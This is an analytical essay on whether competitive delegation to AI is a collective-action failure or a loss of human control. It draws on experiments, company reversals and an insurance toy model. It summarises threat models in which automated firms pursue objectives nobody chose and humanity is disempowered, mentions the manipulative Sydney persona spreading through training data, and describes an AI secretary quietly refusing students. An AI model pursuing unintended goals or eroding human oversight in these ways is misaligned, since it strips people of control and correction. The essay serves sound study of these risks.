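*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how people perform just after losing an AI assistant. In the first, people tried 15 fraction problems online. For the first 12, one group had an assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. They then lost it without warning for the last three. This group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped 20% of them, compared with 11%.

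The gap of 17 percentage points is probably an overestimate of the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so more weak solvers may have stayed in their group. In the second experiment, everyone first took a test without help. Among the 585 people in the final sample, the gap shrank to 6 points (71% with the assistant against 77% without), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

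In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. But people chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The results from Liu and colleagues are better evidence of missed practice and lower effort than of lost skill, because people do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes and those without AI had just practised on a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months. Experienced reviewers have less in common with these participants than with the clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI. Missed practice matters more for the reviewers'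 successors, because a junior who never settles a hard claim alone may never learn how.

### Companies that went back

According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), the payments company Klarna stopped recruiting for over a year and announced in 2024 that AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It later went back to hiring people. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality", and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

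The reversal was small. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna had two new freelance agents at that point and described itself as "very much still AI-first". Later that year its AI agent was doing the work of 853 people, and Siemiatkowski said it had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between 2022 and 2025, as AI took over the work of people who left.

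Klarna also had little to rebuild. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions that the company was still using outsourced human agents. Many people can do that kind of work. Klarna's experience shows that a company can partly reverse course while the people it needs are still available, but it isn't evidence about what happens once they are gone.

Ford came closer to that position. It relied on AI and automated checks to catch faults in its vehicles, but they did not match the judgement of experienced inspectors. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had not preserved what its experienced engineers knew before many of them left, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*. The failure to preserve that knowledge also made the AI worse at detecting problems early.

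GoAuto reports that Ford brought back, hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers over three years, so some of them had never left the company. They now lead quality reviews and train younger staff, and *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives this as one of the company's reasons for hiring them. Ford could fill these roles because enough people with the right experience were still of working age, but fifteen years later many of them would have retired.

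These companies also knew that something was wrong. Ivanova describes an AI ordering system at McDonald's that tried to add bacon to ice cream and put 260 Chicken McNuggets in one customer's order. McDonald's ended the trial after three years. Customers notice and report mistakes like these at once, but they seldom do so when an insurer wrongly pays a claim.

### The production web

Companies may be harder to bring back under human management once they deal mainly with each other. Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a story in which companies automate their management under competitive pressure. He calls the result a "production web".

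The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade with each other because they can agree deals faster that way. Eventually they need no suppliers outside the group. They replace nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and stop using banks that are too slow for them, which leaves regulators with no paper trail to follow. The companies are also hard to take to court, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

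By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they already depend on the companies for basic needs. In one version of the story, governments could shut them down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

In Critch's three versions of the story, companies automate different jobs first and the banks respond differently, but the ending is the same. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps pushing companies towards faster production, so stopping one company would achieve little.

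The insurers' software has no aims, but the companies in Critch's story end up with objectives that nobody chose. Their systems learned to do whatever produced good business results early on, and that behavior gradually stops matching what people need. The story would be harder to believe if every system served its owners faithfully, because the owners could tell their companies to grow food. It would then need a reason for owners to stop giving such instructions. For instance, they might stop meeting with their automated managers because rivals that had already stopped were moving faster.

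### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument that people could permanently lose influence without any AI system seeking power. Its starting point is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these systems have never been able to work without people.

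#### Why the economy, culture and the state have served people

In the economy, people do most of the work and most of the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour has stayed around 60% for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. Those workers then spend their wages on what they want. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

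Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate work to AI. A company can copy software in moments, but training an expert takes years. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that hardly apply to software. People may even stop learning a skill before AI can replace it, because they expect it soon will.

Culture, which here includes beliefs and customs as well as art and media, has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write and spread material themselves, so a harmful idea might survive without healthy followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and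 this material entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then easily adopt the same personality.

A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who want skilled workers and a motivated army have a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which machines might never do, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

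#### Why the three might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't rely on the state to protect them from a bad economy, or on voters to protect them from a bad state, because influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the laws they won would make them even richer.

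Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. If the state regulated AI-made media to protect its citizens, it would gain more power over what they read and believe.

#### Why the loss might be permanent

People usually resist bad treatment by striking, boycotting, voting or protesting. Most of these methods work because somebody needs their labour, money or cooperation. Delegating more to AI would reduce that need, so people would gradually lose the means of reversing the delegation. A country or company that limited its delegation would also risk losing out to competitors that did not.

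In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and they might not notice the loss because they are prospering. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the past, a system that failed to keep its people alive eventually collapsed for lack of workers and soldiers. An automated system would not need those people to keep running. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the loss of influence to be "effectively irreversible", and think it could end in human extinction. They believe people can still prevent disempowerment, but say that nobody has a plausible plan for doing so.

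The argument explains well how people could lose bargaining power, but it is less convincing on whether the loss would be permanent. Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, because workers must also be able to withhold their labour, which slaves could not do. And some people keep their influence after others stop needing their work. Pensioners vote, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs human soldiers and officials, but then the loss would be permanent only if AI replaced people almost everywhere, including in the army and police. They do not estimate how likely that is or how fast it would happen, and they list the tipping points among the questions for future research.

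### A state of vulnerability

A society can also be in danger before it has lost any control. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. AI systems could create this situation by getting around their restrictions, but people could also create it by misjudging a system, accepting more risk in return for more useful software, or giving in to pressure to keep up with rivals.

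A malfunction would trigger the loss of control. The AI system might pursue goals that nobody intended, or it might break in an unexpected way. Stix and colleagues mention older language models that explained the word "distribute" when asked about an unrelated string of characters. They doubt that anyone could rule out such faults in advance, so they think a vulnerable society would very probably lose control eventually. If the chance were 1% every year, it would add up to about 63% over a century, but the safeguards and emergency plans they recommend are meant to lower the yearly chance.

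Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Stix and colleagues think that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. Both ideas apply to the insurers on a small scale. The market loses 60 million a year even though the software works as instructed. It is also more exposed to malfunctions than before, because a faulty update that paid every invoice twice would run until someone noticed how much money was gone.

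### When going back stops being worth it

The insurers' case can show how long a group has to reverse its decision. If all ten companies return to review together, each gains 6 million a year, or 30 million over five years. But each must first pay a *reversal cost* to recruit and train reviewers and rebuild its records. Suppose this cost is 5 million on the day they drop review and grows by 40% a year. The figures below are in millions for each company.

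| Years after dropping review | Reversal cost | Five-year gain if all return | Yearly charge needed to make one company return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 30 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 30 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 37.6 | 30 | 10.5 |

The cost of switching back passes 30 million in the sixth year, and after that the switch no longer pays for itself within five years. Counting ten years of gains instead would raise the limit to 60 million, but would give companies only about two more years to act, because the cost doubles roughly every two years.

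The last column shows the yearly charge a regulator would need to make a company restore review, if the company expected to pay it for five years. The charge must exceed the 3 million a year that the company gains by staying without review, plus a fifth of the reversal cost. A charge slightly above 4 million is enough if the regulator acts at once, but a regulator who waits five years needs more than twice as much. A charge of 9 million, equal to the harm each company does to its rivals, stops working in the sixth year, the same year that a joint return to review stops being worthwhile.

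Reversing delegation can be worthwhile but more than a company can afford. The financially weak insurer can survive losing at most 7 million in a year, and reversing costs more than that after the first year. From then on, it would need a loan to reverse, even though it would gain 30 million over five years by doing so.

In the seventh year the companies could still restore review if they were willing to lose money on it. This would be impossible only if no amount of money could bring review back, for instance because nobody was left who could do or teach the job. Even then, people could probably work out how to do it by trial and error, as the first claims reviewers did. Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe a more lasting kind of impossibility, in which people know what they want to change but no longer have the power to change it.

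### Whether either point marks a loss of control

One proposal is that a collective-action failure becomes a loss of control when it is no longer worth reversing. This has some merit, because a collective-action failure requires a better outcome that the group could still reach together. By the sixth year, an agreement to bring back review would leave the insurers worse off, at least over five years. They are then living with the result of an earlier failure to coordinate rather than still failing to coordinate.

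But people can control things that are not worth changing. A family that regrets buying its house but doesn't want to pay to move again still controls where it lives. The date when companies lose control would also depend on how far ahead they plan. With the same software and staff, companies that plan ten years ahead would lose control about two years later than companies that plan five years ahead. The calculation also leaves out costs to everyone else. If each company's mistakes also cost claimants 2 million a year, a return would remain worthwhile for companies and claimants together until the seventh year.

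The other proposal is that control ends when reversal becomes impossible. This is much harder to dispute, because the ten companies could not then restore review even with a joint plan. It also fits Chin and colleagues' view that being unable to change one's goals is one way of losing control. However, it would be of little use to a regulator, who would learn that control was lost only when she could do nothing about it.

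Roads and electricity are a problem for both proposals. A country could not give up electricity without enormous harm, yet few people would say that it had lost control to its power stations. One reply is that hardly anyone wants to give up electricity, whereas the insurers would like their old market back. But people also regret some technologies that don't involve AI. In a town where households buy cars one by one, the buses may lose so many passengers that they stop running, and the town can't easily go back even if most residents would rather have kept them.

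Kulveit and colleagues instead reply that earlier technologies made people more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people still had to decide what to do with the results. AI could take over those decisions too. The difference is real, but it depends on what AI will be able to replace, since software that only settles insurance claims is as narrow as a calculator.

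People can still correct technologies they cannot abandon. The town can lower its speed limits, charge for parking or pay for a new bus, and its residents can tell whether the traffic has improved. The auditing insurer can correct its software even if it never returns to full review. Delegation that is hard to reverse becomes a loss of control when the people who rely on it can no longer tell what needs correcting or can no longer correct it.

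For the insurers, that could happen well before the sixth year. Suppose the last people who can recognise a badly settled claim leave the industry after three years. Returning to review would then cost each company 13.7 million and gain it 30 million. But every company would already be like the blind insurer, able to see its losses but not which claims had caused them.

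## Whether people can still agree to limit delegation

If the last people who can recognise a badly settled claim leave after three years, the ten insurers have about that long to agree to bring review back. An agreement that held would be very good evidence that they had collective control over review, because they would have exercised it. Failure would be weaker evidence that they lacked control, since they might have been able to agree but never seriously tried, or might have disagreed over a detail that a second meeting would have settled.

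Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that the insurers are able to reach an agreement, and assumes that a group able to agree succeeds in 40% of its attempts. After one failure, she should lower that chance to about 38%, and after five failures to about 7%. A single success would raise it to 100%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all five fail for the same curable reason, such as a missing legal power, she should in effect count them as one failure.

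### Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting communities tended to meet when they managed a shared resource without a central ruler. One of her examples was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The village had to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many it sent. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine.

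**Clear membership** means that everyone knows who must follow the rules. Insurers need a licence, so a regulator has a list of them. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so that group is also easy to identify. But companies that use AI are too numerous and varied for one agreement to cover, though a single industry could have its own.

Limits on delegation are much harder to monitor than limits on grazing. Nobody outside an insurer can see whether a person read a claim before approving it, and a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target. An insurance regulator could send each company a hundred staged claims a year and count how many mistakes get through, but she would not learn whether a person or better software caught the rest.

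**Graduated penalties** start small and grow with repeated offences. This would suit the financially weak insurer, which might cut its reviewers in a bad year and restore them in the next. A company that kept offending would eventually have to pay more than the 3 million a year it gains by dropping review. The insurers' own threat is far from graduated, because they would all drop review after a single breach.

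**A say in the rules** means most of the people who live under them can help change them. The ten boards could easily give themselves a say, but reviewers, policyholders and the injured cyclist would have no vote.

Ostrom's other conditions are that the rules fit local circumstances, that members can settle disputes easily, that governments let them organise, and that large systems build up from smaller ones. The first may be the hardest to keep meeting. Cows ate roughly the same in 1900 as in 1517, so a grazing rule could still fit after centuries, but a rule about which claims a person must read could be out of date within a year.

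### A conference that limited submissions

Reviewers' attention is a shared resource at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for the 2027 conference, and perhaps many more without new rules.

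After long debate, the 99-member programme committee voted to limit each author to five papers. Authors must also make their papers public under their own names and record a video explaining the work. The conference's steering committee approved the changes.

Authors who dislike these rules can send their work elsewhere, but they can't submit a sixth paper to STOC unless the chair grants an exception under its call for papers. The rules therefore bind people who never agreed to them, which a pledge among authors could not do. Monitoring is also easy, since anyone can count the papers under a name. The penalties are severe rather than graduated. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by the deadline counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

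STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number and more than the organisers' highest forecast. Nobody knows how many would have arrived without the limit of five papers per author, so the total doesn't prove that the limit had no effect. But the limit restricts only people who would have put their names on six or more papers, so it wouldn't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one each. The committee controlled its own rules but had much less control over the number of papers.

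The rules also do little to limit delegation. Authors, committee members and reviewers may all use AI, though they should disclose it, and reviewers must use it to support their own judgement rather than replace it. An author could let AI find the whole proof, as long as the author can explain it in a video of at least twenty minutes. The video is meant to ensure that authors understand their proofs, even if AI found them.

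The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, chose a rule closer to Törbel's. ICLR's submissions tripled in a year to 60,000, according to STOC's organisers. It is limiting papers whose authors include no reviewer, so authors' access to reviewers' time depends partly on whether they review too. Last year ICLR rejected a quarter of such papers without a full review, but many of the rest were excellent, so the limit may also keep out good work. The excess papers can also move to other conferences unless the conferences agree on limits together.

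### The White House accord

A larger test began on 29 September 2026, when six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of safeguards in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee oversees the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

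The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

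Any of the six can leave the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026) describes it as self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Whether the board makes the accord harder to leave will depend on its powers.

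The accord adds safeguards but does not limit delegation. A developer could meet every deadline while selling all ten insurers the software that replaces their reviewers. The accord is still some evidence of collective control, because six fierce rivals agreed to outside checks and then to a timetable. Rivals who can verify each other's conduct are also more likely to trust a later agreement on limits. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors will examine the developers' safety controls, not how closely customers check what the models decide.

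Unlike Törbel's villagers, the signatories also compete with outsiders who never accepted the rules, including Chinese developers. That competition matters more for a limit on what a company may build or sell than for an audit, which costs a large company little.

### The antitrust suit

Eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

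The alleged agreement rests on public statements, so a company could leave it by changing its mind. A slowdown in AI development might delay some delegation by delaying better models, but it would not limit the decisions that people hand over to AI. Insurers could keep replacing reviewers with the software they already have.

American law generally forbids competitors to *agree* on restraints that harm competition, but allows each to make the same choice independently. This is a problem in an assurance game, where a company wants to say that it will hold back if its rivals do. Such a promise could reassure the rivals, but a plaintiff could also quote it as an offer to collude. Official approval may not remove the risk. In a 1940 price-fixing case, the US Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme gave the companies no immunity. Courts usually treat safety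 standards more leniently than price-fixing, however.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A reasonable argument for their position is that a broad exemption for "safety" could protect ten insurers who agreed to raise premiums and called it a safety measure, as well as ten who agreed to keep their reviewers. Regulators could use guidance to let insurers share fraud warnings and staffing figures but not prices. If the insurers wanted a binding minimum of review, the safest route would be to ask the regulator to impose it, because each company would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its rivals.

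### If everyone had a loyal AI

People might reach agreements more easily if AI negotiated for them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with *Gradual Disempowerment* about this in an online discussion. He agreed with another participant's suggestion that an AI that worked as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, would largely solve the problem. He asked whether the paper's argument was that some people might not get such an AI, or that people would lose influence even if everyone had a loyal AI and kept control of their assets and power. He guessed the second.

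One author confirmed the guess but was not certain of the claim. The author's main question is whether collective-action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If states in an arms race all had very capable AI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a position they could not abandon. A state with a less capable diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out in the end.

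The insurers' figures support both sides. A loyal adviser to one company would recommend dropping review, because that is worth 3 million whatever the others do, and a more intelligent adviser would recommend the same. But ten advisers could draft a contract that takes effect only if all ten companies sign. Each company ends at 0 if everyone signs and at minus 6 million if anyone refuses. Every company does better by signing if the other nine sign, provided that a court will enforce the contract and competition law allows it.

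The same contract gives each company a veto, which is where the author's worry applies. The agreement is worth 60 million a year. If three companies each commit irrevocably to rejecting any deal that gives them less than 25 million of that, their demands total 75 million and no deal is possible. Cleverer advisers might foresee this problem and avoid it, or they might make the same demands faster.

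The author also imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have honest human representatives. Other people in the city grow richer, bid for the land and tax it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell. The representatives fail because the monkeys have too little to bargain with, which is a different problem from a failure to agree. A loyal AI could write the injured cyclist an excellent complaint, but it could not threaten to withhold anything the insurer needs. Greenblatt's case assumes that people begin with control of their assets and power, so much of the disagreement is about whether loyal AI would be enough for them to keep it.

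### Delegation as a commitment

Some experiments suggest that handing a decision to a machine can help people cooperate, because they cannot change the decision afterward. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021). They gave each person in groups of six 40 units of money and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they had a 90% chance of losing it. Some people chose for themselves in every round, while others picked a simple program beforehand to play for them.

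Groups that delegated to programs cooperated more and succeeded more often. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs acted as a commitment, since a player could no longer give in to temptation halfway through or stop contributing in anger at someone who had contributed less. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs, and participants wrongly expected programs to contribute less than people would.

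This game is easier to solve than the insurers' problem. If all six players pay their share of 20, each keeps 20. A player who pays nothing and makes the group fail has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, an average of 4. A player therefore does better by contributing when their own share decides the result. An insurer's choice decides the result only if something like the ten-company contract is in place. A program could hold an insurer to its promise to keep review, but would not give it a reason to make that promise.

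*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative. The paper reviews evidence that a few programs that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation among more selfish people. But it points out that models usually treat such programs as independent of each other, whereas one company might own many of them and use them for its own ends.

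In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested a modern language model in a bargaining game. They put 243 people in groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the model. An *advisor* recommended moves, a *coach* commented on the player's own plan, and a *delegate* made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

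In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for the advisor and less than 3 for the coach. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. Still, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, compared with 19% for the delegate.

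Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because people weakened the AI's offers in the other games. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it. But the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice. Players also did not know when others were using AI, and might have been warier of its offers if they had.

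This experiment doesn't test commitment, because players who delegated one move could make the next one themselves. Players also didn't have to give anything up for the group, since each trade needed both sides' consent. If the result holds, people can sometimes do better without a human check when the check mostly makes them timid. The insurers' case is different because their reviewers catch costly mistakes.

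The insurers could still use delegation itself to limit delegation. Each company could hand its staffing budget to a program that kept human reviewers for as long as the other nine companies did, and that its board could not override for a year. The boards would give up some control over staffing to keep people in charge of doubtful claims. They would need to inspect each other's programs and be sure that none contained a secret exception.

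### Taxes, treaties and people who can still check

People who see competitive delegation as a collective-action failure will want to change companies' incentives or bind them to an agreement, while those who see it as a loss of control will care more about keeping people who can notice a mistake and take back a decision. These remedies overlap, but they can fail for different reasons.

| Remedy | What it needs | How it could fail |
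|---|---|---|
| Tax on companies without review | A government that can tax every competitor and tell who has review | Companies move abroad, or pay reviewers who read nothing |
| Treaty between states | Inspections that rivals trust | A state leaves when it thinks it is falling behind |
| Minimum standard of review | A regulator who can look inside each company | People approve decisions without thinking about them |
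| Permanent staff who can check and take over | A small, protected budget | Boards keep the staff but ignore their findings |

A tax like the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose for automation does not depend on trust between rivals. But no authority can tax rival armies, so states would need a treaty. They might find it easier to verify a ban on a type of weapon than a promise that an officer will think before approving each strike.

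Standards can build on existing supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The framework (OCC, 2026) includes controls that keep a person in the process or watching over it. It comes closer to limiting delegation than the White House accord does, because it concerns the companies that use AI and comes from an agency whose examiners can inspect them. But a framework for examiners is weaker than a fixed minimum of human review, and this one covers only banks.

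Keeping human capacity in place would stop a return to full review from becoming so expensive, though it would not give the insurers their old market back. Suppose each company had to spend half a million a year on a few experienced reviewers, and this kept the cost of restoring full review at 5 million. Over five years, each company would spend 2.5 million to avoid a rise of about 22 million in that cost.

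Such a rule would also be easier to agree on, because a company would gain only half a million a year by breaking it, compared with 3 million by breaking an agreement on full review. If the companies kept to it, that would show that the ten of them can make and keep at least a small agreement. But the boards might then treat the few remaining reviewers as proof that the problem was under control, while each company went on losing about 6 million a year.

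## Meaningful human control across a whole economy

If all ten insurers kept a few experienced reviewers, each could truthfully say that people controlled its software, and the market would still lose 60 million a year. The standard of *meaningful human control* helps explain how both can be true.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, though it still has no agreed definition. The word "meaningful" is there because a person can be present and still control very little, like someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

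### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different, so good results don't prove tracking. In one example, a program learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

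*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

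A system that meets both conditions can still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, the weapon is under meaningful human control and she is to blame.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, wanted something that engineers could act on, and proposed four properties:

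- The system has an explicit boundary around the morally sensitive situations in which it may operate. The boundary covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do, since a hammer can injure people but is meant for nails.
- The people and the AI have suitable and compatible representations, which means roughly that their pictures of the situation fit together.
- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
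- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

One of their two test cases is close to insurance. An employer's software scores job applicants on their faces, words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. The employer sets the pass mark, but nobody explains the scores to the employer or the applicants. A recruiter who had to answer for the rejections would have more responsibility than control.

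### Ten companies that pass and a market that fails

The auditing insurer, which re-examines 500 random claims a month, can meet both conditions for meaningful human control. Suppose its software had learned to refuse claims with handwritten invoices because many old frauds had them. The rule would work until honest village garages started sending them too. If there were enough of these honest claims, the auditors would notice the wrong refusals and the company could change the rule overnight. The software, rules and auditors together therefore track the company's reasons for paying valid claims, except where faults are too rare for the audit to catch. The company also meets the tracing condition if its head of claims knows the software's weak points and accepts that an injured cyclist may blame her for a refusal.

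Now suppose that all ten companies run the same kind of audit, and that no regulator has taken charge of the question.

| Property | One auditing insurer | All ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral boundary | Written rules say which claims the software may refuse | No rule limits how much of the market goes without full review |
| Compatible representations | Auditors compare the software's decisions with the company's policy | Nobody has figures for the whole market |
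| Responsibility matched to authority | The head of claims can change or stop the software | Nobody can restore review everywhere |
| Links to responsible people | Each refusal leads back to the head of claims | Ten decisions lead back to ten boards, but nobody answers for the total |

Changing the companies' reasons shows whether the market tracks them. Suppose mistakes become more expensive, so that each company that drops full review costs every one of the ten, itself included, 3.9 million a year instead of 1 million. With review gone everywhere, each company now loses 39 million a year to save 4 million. The ten together have a far stronger reason to restore review, and every board knows it. Yet none brings its reviewers back, because each still saves 4 million by going without them and bears only 3.9 million of the harm this causes.

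Each company weighs only the tenth of the harm that it bears itself, so the companies restore review only when the cost passes 4 million, although all ten would be better off with it as soon as the cost passes 0.4 million. Between those figures, the market produces the opposite of what all ten want. Outside that range it produces what they want, so anyone who looked only at those cases would think the market tracked the companies' shared reasons. That is the same mistake as trusting the wolf program because every wolf so far had stood in snow.

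The market also fails the tracing condition because, as with the programmers and the commanders, no one person both understands it and answers for it. Each head of claims understands and answers for only one company's software. An economist who compared all ten companies' accounts might understand the whole market, but nobody would expect her to answer for it, and a minister might have to answer for it without having seen the figures.

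A similar pattern can appear within one office. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the head of a research group whose AI secretary declines meetings for her. Each refusal is sensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the people refused are students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. She cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

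Baum and colleagues recommend that she write down the secretary's purposes and limits, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then regularly inspect the results and revise these instructions. This could work well for her because the secretary acts on her behalf. But nobody gave the ten insurers a joint set of instructions that could be revised in this way.

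### Whose reasons, and which kind

The part-and-whole argument depends on what counts as a reason. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, that is her *motivating* reason. But if it isn't going to rain, she has no *normative* reason to take it, because nothing actually counts in favour of doing so. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

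Baum and colleagues agree, which raises a difficulty for the insurers. A board's motivating reason for dropping review is the 3 million it gains, but is the 9 million this costs the other companies a normative reason for that board to keep review?

Classical utilitarians think moral reasons are the same for everyone, so on their view each board has a reason to prevent a 10 million loss at a cost of 4 million. A company that ignores this reason fails the tracking condition by itself, so not every company passes. But if a director's reasons depend on her role, and her role is to look after her own company, every company can meet the condition while the market fails it. Most company directors probably see their job this way, though that doesn't show the view is correct.

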